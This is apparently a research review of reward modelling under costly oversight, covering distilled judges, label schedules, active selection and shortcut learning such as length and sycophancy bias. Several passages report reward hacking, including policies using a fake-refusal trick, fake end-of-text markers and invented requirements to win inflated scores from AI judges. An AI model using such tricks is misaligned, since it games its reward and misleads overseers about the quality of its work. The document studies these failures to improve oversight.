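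A small reward model trained on an expert's written reasoning could have the same trouble. The expert may spot a mistake in a proof at a glance, and the small model might learn to write equally brief comments without finding the mistakes. It could do better by checking every line, but the expert's reasoning contains no examples of this.

Christiano considers asking the more capable party to work in a simpler way. Working this way can be harder than doing the task itself, because the stronger party must understand in detail what the weaker one can manage. In a variant called "meeting halfway", another model learns to tell the two parties' behavior apart, and its output helps the stronger party act more like the weaker one. Christiano was unsure whether this could work.

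*TeacherGRPO* (2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to move a large model's reasoning closer to what a small model can learn. The large model's reasoning collapsed when it was simply trained to imitate the small one, so the method concentrates on the most useful differences and trims only redundant text. The small model then trains on the adapted reasoning and does better on several reasoning tests than with earlier methods.

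Another remedy is to reward the result and leave the method open. A tower's score, for example, doesn't depend on how fast the AI stacked it. However, someone has to decide what makes a good tower, and flawless demonstrations help little with that. A person whose towers are always both tall and stable never shows which matters more when the AI can't manage both. This is a reason to have a reward model's overseer compare flawed answers as well as good ones.

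### A strong judge and its smaller copies

Liu and colleagues tested several of these options by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned at length before scoring each answer from 0 to 9. Some of these models learned only to predict the score. Others also learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. The reinforcement learning mainly fixed formatting problems, such as endless repetition.

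After training, the judges' agreement with the gold judge ranged from about 80 to 90, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect. A single pass was enough for high agreement. The 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only scores went from 41.7 before training to 87.8 after.

The researchers then used the judges to train policies based on three models, for up to 1,200 updates. Every judge that gave only scores led to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. The policies ended with nearly perfect scores from the judge that trained them and poor scores from the gold judge. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy did not prevent the decline either.

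Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges instead earned very high scores from the gold judge. Access to the gold judge's reasoning seems to have been essential. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the policies hacked their rewards again. Policies also hacked their rewards when a score-only judge used rubrics that the gold judge had written for each prompt.

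| Judge (billions of parameters) | Training | Agreement | Gold judge's final view of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Scores only | 87.8 | Poor |
| 14 | Scores, with rubrics | 89.7 | Poor |
| 4 | Reasoning, by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Poor |
| 8 | Reasoning, by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Poor |
| 4 | The gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Very good |
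| 8 | The gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Very good |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table produced policies that the gold judge rated poorly, while one of the successful judges scored almost four points lower on agreement.

The results also seem to contradict the lesson of the block tower, since copying the stronger judge's method worked better than letting the smaller judges find their own. This may be because the smaller judges were capable of using that method. The judge with 1.7 billion parameters was less successful. Learning the gold judge's reasoning made reward hacking less severe, but the policies still got worse as training continued.

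Longer reasoning helped. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning that the gold judge had written at different effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Average length in tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

The low-effort judge led to more severe reward hacking than the medium-effort judge, and on average only the high-effort judge produced policies that the gold judge rated very highly. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, about 125,000 compared with 164,000, which may explain part of the difference.

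With the extra reasoning, the judge can need at least as much computation as the policy, and the researchers gave each of them four eight-GPU machines. Training was about six times slower with judges that compared answers in pairs than with judges that scored one answer at a time.

But the gold judge's high ratings did not mean the policies were good. The most successful policy relied on the fake-refusal trick, which the gold judge had failed to detect. Its ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then sharply, probably as the policies discovered tricks like this.

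The tricks worked on other judges too. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. The policies based on the other two models scored lower. A policy trained with a pairwise judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult general requests. It inserted fake end-of-text markers and made up extra requirements that its own answer met, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's wishes.

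The likely explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold judge's flaws along with its standards. When a small judge shares those flaws, an output that exploits them can get an undeserved high score from both. A score-only judge has flaws of its own, but outputs that exploit them don't get high scores from the gold judge. However, GPT-4.1 supplied none of the training labels and still gave high scores to outputs that used the same tricks, so this may be a weakness that many AI judges share. In either case, a more faithful copy of the overseer would not have fixed the problem.

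### Large gaps between teacher and student

Research on knowledge distillation has found that a better teacher model can produce a worse student. This is called the capacity gap. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured it in language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They used cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In simplified form, their formula is

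*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *g* × (*A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ)ᵞ

*L*ₛ is the student's loss, *L*ₜ the teacher's loss, *N* the student's size and *D* the amount of text used for distillation. *A*, *B* and the exponents are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor *g* grows as the teacher improves, because the teacher's predictions become harder for the student to match.

As an invented example, suppose three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and the second part of the formula is 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 respectively. The student's loss would be 2.70, 2.60 and 2.65, so the middle teacher is the best choice.

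Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. They describe the capacity gap as a difference in ability to learn, and a difference in size is one case of this. A larger student or more distillation data narrows the gap, and in their formula an unlimited student can match any teacher.

These measurements cover models that predict every word of ordinary text. A reward model predicts only a verdict, which may be much easier, so it's unclear how good an overseer would have to be before its labels became less useful.

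The gap also appears when students learn from written reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. Mixing long and short examples, or examples from large and small teachers, worked better than using one kind alone. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes an older remedy, in which a "teacher assistant", usually a medium-sized model, learns from the teacher and then trains the student.

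*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) suggests that the capacity gap often matters less in practice. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the small-model experiments and compared the students with their own performance before distillation, which earlier work had not done. On five mathematics tests, most students had performed better before distillation, so earlier researchers had mostly been comparing how much distillation harmed the students.

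They also used 15 tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and gave each student all the correct solutions its teacher had produced. When they compared a large teacher with a smaller one, signs of a capacity gap appeared in eight of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped, but when they compared long reasoning with short, the signs appeared in only two of ten. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it solved more problems and so provided more examples. The test sets were small and most results came from a single run, so the counts are approximate.

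The base model's agreement with the overseer is worth measuring before training, because training could reduce it. A much more accurate overseer is usually the better choice, but when two overseers are similarly accurate, the one whose reasoning is easier to imitate may produce the better reward model.

### When the student is the stronger model

In weak-to-strong generalization, the student is more capable than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues studied this as a model for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The student may already understand the task, so the supervisor's labels mainly need to indicate which task to do. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise treats the process as drawing out knowledge the student already has. Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students outperform weaker teachers.

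A strong student that departs from a weak supervisor's label may be correcting a mistake, and researchers try to encourage such corrections. *Trust Functions* (2026), for example, has the student learn when to trust the weak teacher. When the overseer is stronger than the reward model, a disagreement more often means that the reward model has missed something. A method that encourages the reward model to trust its own judgment could then discard the most expensive verdicts.

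A more capable model doesn't necessarily make a good reward model. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on a weaker model's labels and got encouraging results on standard language tasks. But when the task was to predict human preferences, the strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of a strong model trained on ground-truth labels.

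Many reward models will be stronger than their overseer in some ways and weaker in others. In Elasky and colleagues' coding experiment, the larger Qwen model judged almost as well without a critique as the smaller one did with one. If the overseer is the smaller model with a critique, a reward model built from the larger model would start with most of the overseer's accuracy. A reward model built from the smaller model would cost less to run, but it would have to learn much more, without access to the critiques.

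## How many oversight labels a training run needs

Christiano's 2016 essay *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning* describes the problem in general terms. An agent should earn a high reward in every episode, but it sees its reward only in the labeled ones. It can receive labels on random episodes or request them. In language-model training, each rollout is an episode and each label is one verdict from the overseer.

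Christiano's measure of cost, for *N* episodes and *F* requests for feedback, is

*N* + 1000*F*

so one label costs as much as 1,000 episodes. Suppose one run needs 1,000,000 episodes and 5,000 labels, and another reaches the same result with 3,000,000 episodes and 1,000 labels. The first costs 6,000,000 units and the second 4,000,000, so tripling the episodes to save 4,000 labels is worthwhile. If a label cost less than 500 episodes, the first run would be cheaper. Expensive oversight pushes the figure the other way. If a rollout costs one cent to generate and score, the $86 expert review from GDPval costs as much as 8,600 rollouts, and the first run costs almost four times as much as the second.

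The unlabeled episodes can also improve the reward itself. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) studied robots that receive rewards in a few settings, such as a laboratory, and must learn in many others without rewards. Their algorithm trains a policy where rewards are available and treats that policy's behavior as a demonstration of the task. It then infers a reward that would explain the demonstration, also using experience from the unlabeled settings. This worked better than fitting a reward model to the labels alone, as most language-model training does.

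### Same budget, different schedules

Christiano's formula gives the number of labels but not when the developer collects them. The developer trains the first reward model on an initial set of labels. The refresh rate is the number of new labels collected per policy update after that. Dividing the number of rollouts by the number of labels gives the average number of rollouts each label covers.

In the earlier example, 5,000 labels covered 1,024,000 rollouts, or about 205 rollouts per label. A developer could buy all 5,000 at the start, or buy 2,000 at the start and three more per update for 1,000 updates. Both schedules cost the same under the formula and have the same number of rollouts per label, but the reward models will differ because the second schedule includes labels for outputs the policy learned to write during training.

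### Why the first labels go stale

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a larger initial set can't fully solve this problem. Let *L*ᵢ(*θ*) be the average loss of a reward model with weights *θ* on pairs of answers from the policy after it has changed. Let *θ*° be the best weights for the original policy's answers and *θ*\* the best weights for the current policy's answers. Then

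*L*ᵢ(*θ*°) ≥ *L*ᵢ(*θ*\*)

and the two sides are typically equal only for the first update. More labels on the original policy's answers bring the reward model closer to *θ*°, which is no longer the target.

Suppose an overseer's score for a summary rises by one point for every ten words up to 100 words, then falls at the same rate. The reward model can fit only a straight line, and it is trained on summaries of 40 to 80 words from the original policy. It correctly learns that longer summaries score higher in that range. Training then pushes the policy to write 160 words, where the reward model predicts 16 points and the overseer gives 4. A million more labels on short summaries would not change the line. A more flexible reward model could represent the drop after 100 words, but the short summaries would give it no evidence of the drop.

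Ackermann and colleagues propose reusing the old labels instead of buying new ones. They retrain the reward model periodically and give each labeled pair the weight

*w* = [*π*ᵢ(*y*ʷ | *x*) × *π*ᵢ(*y*ˡ | *x*)] / [*π*₁(*y*ʷ | *x*) × *π*₁(*y*ˡ | *x*)]

where *π*₁ is the original policy and *π*ᵢ the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each answer, the pair counts nine times as much. On summarization and chatbot tasks, this produced better policies than standard training with the same labels.

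However, reweighting can leave very few useful labels. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², is then only about 39 equally weighted labels. Reweighting also can't teach the reward model to penalize a new flaw in the policy's answers if no labeled answer contains it. It can probably lengthen the time between label refreshes, but it can't replace them once the policy's answers have changed a lot.

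### From single collections to repeated rounds

Developers have spread labels over training since the first large experiments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the Atari runs began with 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's play. The rate of labeling then fell roughly in proportion to

5,000,000 / (*T* + 5,000,000)

where *T* is the number of frames so far. The rate halved after 5 million frames and ended at about a eleventh of its initial value after 50 million. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

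Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the approach to GPT-2. In each comparison, a person chose the best of four texts. Where collection continued during training, the number of labels required before episode *n* was

*l*(*n*) = *N*₀ + (*N*ᵣ − *N*₀) × [1 − (1 − *n* / 2,000,000)²]

with *N*₀ labels at the start and *N*ᵣ by the end. Halfway through the 2,000,000 episodes, the researchers had therefore collected 75% of the later labels. They retrained the reward model 19 times.

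The value of collecting labels throughout training depended on the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained this way 71% of the time over one trained on labels collected all at once. For continuing a text in a positive or descriptive style, the two policies did about equally well, and 5,000 labels worked as well as 20,000. The style tasks had 400 episodes per label, and the summaries, with 60,000 labels, had 33. A reward model probably needs few labels to recognize positive language because the underlying language model already represents it well.

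Later projects collected labels in batches. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training a policy, although the team changed its procedures as labels accumulated. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, annotators more often found the two answers they were comparing about equally good. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes further rounds, in which the reward model trained on all preference data collected up to that point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, used only the latest batches.

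Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested such schedules in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using models in place of human raters. Each of the four rounds used 1,000 new comparisons and 6,000 policy-training steps. Reward models trained on all the comparisons so far did better than those trained only on the latest round or on a sample of fixed size. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. The largest reward model had only 160 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for current systems.

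*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared three schedules for collecting labels, using a 9-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind. The first collected every label on answers from the original policy. The second collected 25,600 labels at a time on answers from the latest policy, then retrained the policy and reward model from their starting points. The third updated both models after every 64 labels. The second and third did much better than the first. A version that also chose which answers to compare needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the first schedule with 200,000.

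Even with frequent refreshes, the policy's performance under existing online methods fell sharply after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the reward signal for every answer. Extrapolating from much smaller runs, they also project that a million labels could match a billion collected all at once.

| Year | Task | Labels | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
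| 2017 | Atari games | 5,500 | Throughout training, at a falling rate |
| 2019 | Writing in a given style | 5,000 | One collection was enough |
| 2019 | Summaries | 60,000 | Throughout training, at a falling rate |
| 2023 | Llama 2 chat models | Over 1,000,000 | 14 weekly batches |
| 2025 | Following instructions, simulated raters | 4,000 | Four rounds |
| 2026 | General prompts, simulated raters | Under 20,000 | After every 64 labels |

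All these labels are quick comparisons, so the counts don't transfer directly to expensive oversight.

### Ye and Benton's two experiments

Ye and Benton's experiments are a closer match because the verdicts they studied contain a full written critique. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories from 500 training prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read roughly 300 alignment research proposals and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on each. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert and could reason for up to 32,000 tokens before grading each plan.

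The full performance gap, defined by training directly on the expert's scores, was 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. In one baseline, each policy's underlying model graded the work using the expert's instructions. Training on those grades recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans before the expert's scores began to fall. Another baseline used the expert's feedback to improve the policy's instructions without changing its weights. It recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans.

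Ye and Benton first tried to improve the reward model through its prompt. For the main version, the loop was:

1. Sample new work from the policy and collect the expert's critiques and scores.
2. Have the expert model write several grading rubrics, each based on ten graded examples.
3. Measure how well each rubric's scores track the expert's on 800 to 960 validation samples, using advantage correlation, and combine the best three.
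4. Train the policy for 50 updates, then have the expert grade 100 new samples.
5. Continue training if the expert's scores have held up. Otherwise, return to the first step.

The improved grader recovered about 35% of the gap in both settings. It needed 50 times fewer expert labels than direct training for stories and 30 times fewer for research plans. For research plans, however, the unimproved grader recovered 39%. Putting graded examples directly into the prompt mostly failed, except in a version with separate examples for each story prompt, which also recovered around 35% but needed about 5,000 labels.

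Most of the expert's work went into choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimization, and very little into teaching the reward model. One rubric needs ten graded examples, while the checks use 100 labels every 50 updates, an average of two per update. A developer who budgets only for the reward model's training data could therefore greatly underestimate how many labels the run needs.

### Labels per update and per rollout

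Fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's full grading traces worked much better. Ye and Benton trained it on an initial set of labels for the original policy's work, then added labels for the current policy's work at fixed intervals. The initial set had to be large because fine-tuning on a small set made the Qwen reward model track the expert less closely than before.

The table converts their schedules into rates. Each update used 64 rollouts in the story experiments and 128 in the research-plan experiments. The last two columns leave out the initial sets.

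| Setting and schedule | Initial labels | Refresh | Gap recovered | Labels per update | Rollouts per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 every 800 updates | 100% | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 every 500 | About 80% | 9 | 7.1 |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 every 500 | About 80% | 3 | 21.3 |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 every 250 | 100% | 12 | 10.7 |
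| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 every 250 | 100% | 6 | 21.3 |

Full recovery took a third as many labels as direct training for stories and a tenth as many for research plans. The ultra-light schedule for stories took as few as a twentieth. These savings imply that direct training on stories used around 150,000 expert scores, the heavy schedule around 50,000 and the ultra-light one around 7,500. The last two totals fit an initial set followed by three refreshes, with 20,000 + 3 × 10,000 labels for the heavy schedule and 3,000 + 3 × 1,500 for the ultra-light one. The initial set would then make up 40% of the labels in each schedule. In a longer run its share would shrink, and the total would depend mostly on the refresh rate.

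The light and ultra-light story schedules recovered about the same share of the gap, even though the light schedule used three times as many labels. The ultra-light schedule made nine passes through its labels instead of three, so the reward model trained on the same number of examples at each refresh, counting repeats. The extra passes may have partly made up for having fewer labels. Ye and Benton attribute the weaker results of both schedules mainly to unstable training in later rounds, and think better settings might fix this. If so, 3,000 initial labels might have been enough for a full recovery on stories too.

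These rates are hard to apply to a run of a different size. The run in the earlier example has 1,000 updates with 1,024 rollouts each. At 21.3 rollouts per label, it would need about 48,000 labels, or 24,000 hours of expert time at 30 minutes per label. At three to six labels per update, it would need 3,000 to 6,000 labels, plus an initial set. The lower estimate seems more plausible if labels become outdated because the policy changes, since a larger batch doesn't necessarily make each update larger. But developers often pair larger batches with larger updates, and Ye and Benton didn't vary the batch size within either setting.

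The evidence is also limited because Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and runs with identical data could differ considerably. They report that this variation was small compared with the differences between methods, but it could matter when choosing between similar schedules. Human experts would also be less consistent than the language models used in their place, so a reward model would probably need more labels from humans.

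### Critiques, scores and refresh intervals

A developer can also save labels by collecting more information with each one. Ye and Benton tested this by showing the reward model either the expert's full grading trace or only the written feedback, without the score. The reward model then graded the same story. They discarded any response that mentioned the extra information and trained the reward model to produce the remaining responses without seeing the expert's comments.

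For stories, both versions recovered about 80% of the gap with 3,000 initial labels and 1,500 per refresh, matching direct training on full traces with the same amount of data. An expert who writes a useful critique may therefore not need to decide whether a story deserves 71 or 74.

Training the reward model on scores alone worked much worse than training it on written feedback. Ye and Benton trained one to predict only the expert's number, using the heavy schedule's 20,000 initial labels and 10,000 per refresh. Each refresh made its scores agree with the expert's again, but the policy over-optimized against it within 200 updates every time. The policy took much longer to over-optimize against reward models trained on written feedback, which used less than a sixth of the labels.

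The models in this comparison differed in more than their labels, because the score-only model gave its verdict in a single pass while the others wrote out their reasoning first. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the extra computation. Liu and colleagues' results with the gold judge's reasoning are consistent with this.

The refresh interval has to suit the reward model. Refreshing every 500 or 800 updates worked for models trained on critiques, but at those intervals a score-only model would stay in use for hundreds of updates after it had stopped being reliable. At the heavy schedule's rate of 12.5 labels per update, a developer could instead refresh a score-only model every 150 updates with 1,875 labels, though Ye and Benton didn't test this. The form of the labels also matters because, as Arbital points out, comparisons remain usable as a policy improves, whereas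 the standard for absolute scores may need continual adjustment.

Waiting too long is harmful because an over-optimized policy is hard to repair. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover even with a newer reward model. Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable. Ye and Benton also restarted from the original policy when training on stories. Reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, while one trained only on the original policy's stories didn't. If computing time is cheap compared with expert time, a developer can therefore use a first run mainly to collect labels, then train the final policy from the beginning with the improved reward model.

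### Choosing what to label

Active selection means choosing the rollouts whose labels should improve the reward model most. In the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison provides *p*(1 − *p*) of information about the gap between two scores, where *p* is the chance that the overseer prefers the first answer. This is 0.25 for a tie (*p* = 0.5) and about 0.05 when *p* is 0.95, so the tie provides about five times as much information. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds on this idea with a method that favors near-ties and a problem-dependent guarantee on the number of labels.

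Knowing the exact difference in reward between two answers may not improve the policy, for instance if the policy almost never writes either answer. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, therefore aim comparisons at the uncertain differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a simplified setting, they prove that the total reward lost over *T* rounds grows as *T*^((*β*+1)/(*β*+2)), where *β* controls the balance between higher reward and drift from the original policy. With *β* = 1, the average loss per round halves when the number of rounds increases eightfold.

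When several reward models predict a tie on average, another label is more useful if their individual predictions differ. If ten models each give an answer a 50% chance of winning a comparison, another label will probably add little. If five give it 10% and five give it 90%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which group is right.

Asghari and colleagues add 100 small networks to the reward model, sample 16 answers to each prompt and request a label for the pair on which the networks disagree most. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral." This method achieved the tenfold saving over a single collection, but part of that saving came from fresh labels and the change that prevented collapse.

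Other selection methods have given mixed results. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 language models and tested ways of choosing two answers for a judge to compare. The table shows improvements over the starting model, in points out of 100. The policies were trained with DPO, and their scores are averages over four benchmarks. The reward-model scores come from RewardBench 2.

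| Pair chosen for labeling | Policies | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One likely to be good, one likely to be bad | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large expected differences in quality outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the original dataset. Random selection worked fairly well for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that variety matters more for them than large differences in quality.

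These results conflict with the preference for near-ties. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that clear differences give a less noisy signal, and Meta discarded pairs of similar quality when it trained Llama 3. However, as a policy improves, its rollouts may become more alike in quality. A reward model trained only on obvious differences might then be unable to rank them, so a developer may need comparisons between closely matched rollouts later in training.

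Several experiments showed no benefit from choosing samples deliberately instead of at random. Ye and Benton tried choosing the samples on which the reward model's repeated grades varied most, and those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method improved the reward model more than random selection did, either at the start or after a refresh. The disagreement method also couldn't have saved many labels, because the expert had to grade every candidate first. They tested selection only for examples used in prompts, where a rubric draws on about ten samples, so selection might still help with fine-tuning on thousands.

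*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection with DPO on policies of up to 7 billion parameters. The method chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then response pairs with a large predicted difference. It gave little or no improvement over random selection and made each cycle about 20 times slower. It did prevent some collapses in the weakest model. Under one judge, that model's general abilities fell by about 10 points on average with random selection but stayed level with active selection. In 2017, choosing the clips on which three reward models disagreed most made results worse on some tasks. However, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports a gain over random selection for labels on individual reasoning steps.

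The extra computation would matter less when oversight is expensive. If an expert will spend half an hour on a rollout, a few minutes of computing time to choose it is reasonable, provided that the choice improves the reward model. Because the results are mixed, it would be sensible to run a small trial against random selection before committing a whole budget.

A developer who uses active selection should still keep a separate set of randomly chosen labels for measurement. Selected cases are often unusually difficult or clear, so agreement on them can be very different from agreement on ordinary rollouts.

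## When the reward model learns surface features of the verdicts

However a developer chooses the labels, those labels determine the reward model's scores only for outputs like the ones the overseer judged. More than one rule can fit the labels, so the reward model may learn the overseer's reasons or a surface feature that usually accompanies a good verdict, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. *DynaCF* (2026) calls learning the surface feature shortcut learning, which means relying on correlations that predict the training labels but don't match the intended task.

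### How length can replace quality

Suppose an expert compares 1,000 pairs of answers and picks the longer one in 900 of them, because thorough answers tend to be long. A reward model that always picks the longer answer would match the expert on 90% of these pairs, and on about 90% of held-out pairs collected the same way. Only the 100 pairs in which the expert chose the shorter answer can show that the model ignores quality.

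Those 100 pairs do influence training. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the best a length-only model can do is give the longer answer a 90% chance of winning. Its average loss is then

−(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.33

compared with 0.69 for guessing. Length alone has removed more than half of the loss, and about 71% of what remains comes from the 100 exceptions. The model could reduce that remainder by learning what the expert cared about. It could also memorize the exceptions or find a second cue, and either may be easier than learning to spot a flawed proof.

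Training a policy on the length-only reward model teaches the policy to pad its answers, so length and quality conflict more often. If they conflict in 40% of comparisons instead of 10%, the reward model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%.

*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) describes a controlled test of models that predict people's ratings of image quality. The researchers put a cue in each prompt and, for some models, made it match the ratings in the training data. Those models did slightly better than the others as long as the cue matched. When the researchers reversed a cue that stated the quality outright, the correlation between predicted and human rankings fell from 0.88 to about zero. When they reversed a cue based on text length, which doesn't describe quality, the correlation still fell by about 0.30. Models trained with unrelated cues stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 throughout.

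### Why expensive oversight raises the risk

At the same rate of exceptions, 5,000 labels would include about 500 pairs that separate length from quality. The other 4,500 would take experts 2,250 hours at half an hour each, and all of them would fit either rule.

Developers also often discard the reasons for the verdicts. An expert may choose the longer of two treatment plans because it mentions a dangerous drug interaction. If the developer stores only the choice, the plan's length explains it as well as the mention of the interaction does. This may be part of why Ye and Benton's score-only reward model failed much sooner than the ones trained on critiques.

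A reward model that never sees the debates may learn which kinds of answers tend to win them. Critics might find an unusual program easier to attack than one that follows a familiar pattern, even when the unusual program is correct. The reward model could then learn to favor programs that look conventional.

How a judge's biases affect the reward model depends on what triggers them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* examines whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage. Confident delivery that sways the judge mostly adds noise if speakers use it equally often for good and bad answers and the reward model is given only the answers. But the reward model can learn to reward anything in the answer itself that sways the judge.

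Debate judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In the five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, these acceptances made up between 67% and 100% of the judge's errors after a debate. If the wrongly accepted answers share a recognizable feature, such as a plausible but incomplete explanation, a reward model trained on the verdicts will learn to favor that feature.

### Length and sycophancy in early reward models

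Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Long Way to Go* how a small imbalance in the labels can become a strong preference in the reward model. They trained reward models on three sets of comparisons, then used those models to train policies with 7 billion parameters. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to a target.

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
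|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

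To separate length from other improvements, the researchers compared answers in the same 20-token band before and after training. On web questions, almost all the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned one on all three tasks. The AI annotators who decided the win rates may have favored length themselves. But the policies trained only on length also did better than choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting policy, even where the trained policies' answers were shorter.

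The training data help explain the amplification. The reward models learned little from most pairs, for which they predicted a near-tie. They became confident mostly on pairs in which the longer answer had won. When they were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer answer.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied people's bias toward sycophancy, which means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. This model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness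 also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

Researchers tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections higher when they came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

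*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows that explanation. It reports that the answers people preferred in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate, so a reward model that favors agreement is relying on a cue that is often right.

### Copied biases and invented cues

A reward model may favor a feature because the overseer did, or because training exaggerated a weak correlation between the feature and the overseer's verdicts. A developer can distinguish these cases by having the overseer and the reward model judge a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in that feature. If only the reward model favors the version with the feature, training has created or exaggerated the preference. If the overseer favors it too, the reward model has copied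 the overseer's preference, which may or may not be justified.

Such pairs are hard to make because a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its grammar or change its tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson et al., 2024) addresses this by having the language model add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites cancels many of the accidental changes, because both have been through the language model.

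Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged every pair. Across all the reward models and AI judges tested, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

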